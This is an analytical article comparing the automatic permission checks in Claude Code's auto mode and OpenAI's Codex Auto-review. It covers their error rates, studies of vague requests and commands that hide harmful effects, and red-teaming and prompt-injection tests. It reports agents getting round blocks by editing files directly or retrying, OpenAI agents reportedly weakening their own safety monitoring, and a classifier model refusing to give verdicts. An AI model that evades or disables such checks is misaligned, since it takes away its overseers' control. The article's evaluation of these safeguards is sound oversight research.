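Nobody is there to answer in an unattended run, so in March Claude Code ended the run when it reached the limit. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This is convenient but weakens a limit that Anthropic described as a backstop against agents that keep trying. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent would more likely than not succeed within four attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true odds are probably lower.

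Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, whatever the user says in the conversation. A user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Before running a command that would delete a whole disk or home folder, Claude Code in a terminal asks the user, and it denies the command if nobody responds within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such commands without asking. This handles an absent approver well, because Claude Code never treats a missing response as approval.

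*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals within OpenAI. But the instruction not to work around a block works only if the agent follows it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

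### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in March 2026. It measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and misses on 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

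The second stage removes most of the first stage's false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 170 safe actions in every 2,000, and the two stages together would block about 8. Adding the second stage would also let through roughly one more dangerous action in every 19,000 actions. That seems a reasonable trade for ordinary coding, though a team whose agents often work with live customer data might prefer the first stage alone.

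Even with both stages, most blocks would still be false alarms at that base rate. A person who received these alerts might soon stop reading them. A blocked agent just tries again, so a false alarm takes some time but nobody's attention. This may be the classifier's biggest advantage over a human approver, and it would hold even if both were equally good at spotting danger.

The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine of the 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In every case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also find harder to spot.

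In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

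Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a big improvement for people who would otherwise bypass all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

### Requests that don't state their limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, tested auto mode on deliberately vague requests. Claude Code was given 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, that didn't fully state which targets it could touch. Of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets, 81% ran.

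Part of the problem was that 36.8% of actions that changed something were project edits, which skip the classifier. When the expected clean-up command wasn't available, agents edited the underlying files instead and got the same result without review. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-bounds actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was so different.

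In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out why. They tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code. In the original runs, the three products' checks approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-bounds actions.

Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke rules that nobody had stated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, it could delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so. A careful human approver who saw only the request couldn't have known these rules either.

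Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and ran the same actions through the checks again.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-bounds actions approved, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
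| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell sharply. The agents also stopped proposing out-of-bounds actions when they repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated. A more powerful classifier was much less help. When the researchers switched Claude Code's classifier to Claude Opus 5.5, it refused to give any second-stage verdicts. Claude Code treated those refusals as blocks, so misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but in another set of tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

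The table can't be used to rank the products, because each check evaluated only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed just 24 out-of-bounds actions compared with 84 for Codex. The checks were also inconsistent. When Claude Code's check evaluated the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. This is another reason to worry about an agent that keeps trying, since an action blocked once may be allowed on a later attempt.

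The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, and few users would write them so well. A more realistic approach is for the agent to ask whose files it may delete before it starts. Yet Anthropic says auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions but also discourages questions that could have prevented most of these errors.

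### Commands that hide what they do

A clear request doesn't help if the command gives no sign of what it will do, as with `cargo build` on a malicious project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With no approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. Each task also had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so an approver that sees only the text can't tell the two apart, however strict it is.

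The paper's own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records what changes. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request, and Caper either keeps them or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, the rate of harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The agent and the model making the decisions stayed the same. In one task, a deployment tool overwrote a source file. Caper undid the change and sent the agent the reason, and the agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself.

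Wu and colleagues measured auto mode's 62.7% rate with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so it doesn't describe the product Anthropic ships. They also designed the tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. The comparison within Claude Code is still good evidence that seeing a command's effects matters more than judging its text strictly. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, so it keeps the network off, which rules out many real tasks.

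Willison raised the same problem in August with an imagined attack. A software package includes instructions for the agent to download model files before running its tests, and the program that downloads them also steals the user's data. He wrote that he wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Anthropic's evidence for changing the default

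When Anthropic announced in August that auto mode would become the default, it published the tester experiment and several other results, including a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of the manual ones. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity, so the result doesn't depend on how Anthropic defined serious harm.

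Besides the differences in users and tasks, the way sessions are flagged could distort the comparison. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag. If the safety systems flag attempts as well as completed harm, auto mode's blocked attempts would add many harmless sessions to its flagged total. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode ended in serious harm. If 1,000 manual sessions were flagged, the share ending in serious harm would be 6.3%. If blocked attempts raised auto mode's flagged total to 2,625, its share would be 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same.

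The red-teaming results are more convincing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

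Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This includes attacks Anthropic had worked on, so it probably overstates the improvement slightly. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The company tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none worked against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in 1,000 worked against Anthropic's latest models even with permissions bypassed. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to block, and the test mostly shows how well the models themselves resisted. Repeating an attack ten times also adds less information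 than trying ten different ones.

The claim that auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests is the weakest. It compares people on business plans who use auto mode with people who don't, and heavy users of coding agents are probably more likely to adopt it. Anthropic doesn't report how many pull requests the same people shipped before they switched. More pull requests also may not mean more useful work, since He and colleagues found that people examined a smaller share of changes as the number of changes grew.

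*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site that draws on customers' impressions, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. This is expected, since auto mode removes most prompts. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, which the article calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". Those refusals could also be false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 safe actions has about a 10% chance of at least one.

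Anthropic benefits when customers leave its agent running for longer, and all the results it chose to publish in August favoured the change. It gave no new figures for how often the classifier raises false alarms or misses real overreach, which would best show whether it had improved since March. The red-teaming results deserve more weight than the others because Apollo kept some of its attacks secret.

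### OpenAI puts the sandbox first

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, but relies on it for fewer decisions. Codex works inside a sandbox that by default lets it edit files in certain folders and run local commands without network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way, and after the other three it asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

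Auto-review approves about 99% of requests, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. It still refused 90.3% of the overreach cases that OpenAI invented for a test. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

The two companies disagree about what the approver should see. Auto-review reads the agent's visible messages and tool outputs but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up itself. Yang and colleagues found that tool outputs didn't reduce misses overall when requests were vague. Once they stated the limits, adding the outputs cut misses from 9% to 2%, because the classifier could check, for example, who owned a job before the agent cancelled it. But they didn't test attacks on the classifier itself, which are Anthropic's main reason for hiding tool outputs, so Anthropic's choice may still be right for agents that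 read a lot of untrusted material.

Each design leaves some actions unchecked. Claude Code's classifier doesn't review ordinary project edits, and Auto-review doesn't review anything the sandbox allows, including commands that delete files in the project. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms they tested would never have reached its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

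Sandboxes would do more against Willison's imagined package, because a program can't send stolen data to a server it can't reach. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires the sandbox internally, limits which sites Codex can contact, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code users can combine a sandbox with auto mode. A sandboxed command then starts without network access, and the agent must name the sites the command needs so that the classifier can review them along with the command. The classifier could still approve the wrong site, but judging a list of sites is much easier than predicting what an unknown program will do.

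### Who gets auto mode now

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers and advised them to use it in isolated environments. After the August change for Pro, Max and Team plans, Anthropic extended the default to every plan for sessions started in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this on November 12. Unattended runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

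Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Vorwerck describes two customers who limit auto mode. A Gusto engineer switches out of it and checks each action by hand when working on production systems, and a manager at Garner Health set it not to approve messages to other people.

But users have to notice that a task has become high-stakes and remember to switch modes. An ask rule is more dependable because it prompts the user even in auto mode. A team could write one for `terraform apply`, which changes cloud infrastructure, and leave routine commands to the classifier. The rule would still miss the same change made through another command, so the team would also need to limit what the agent's login can alter.
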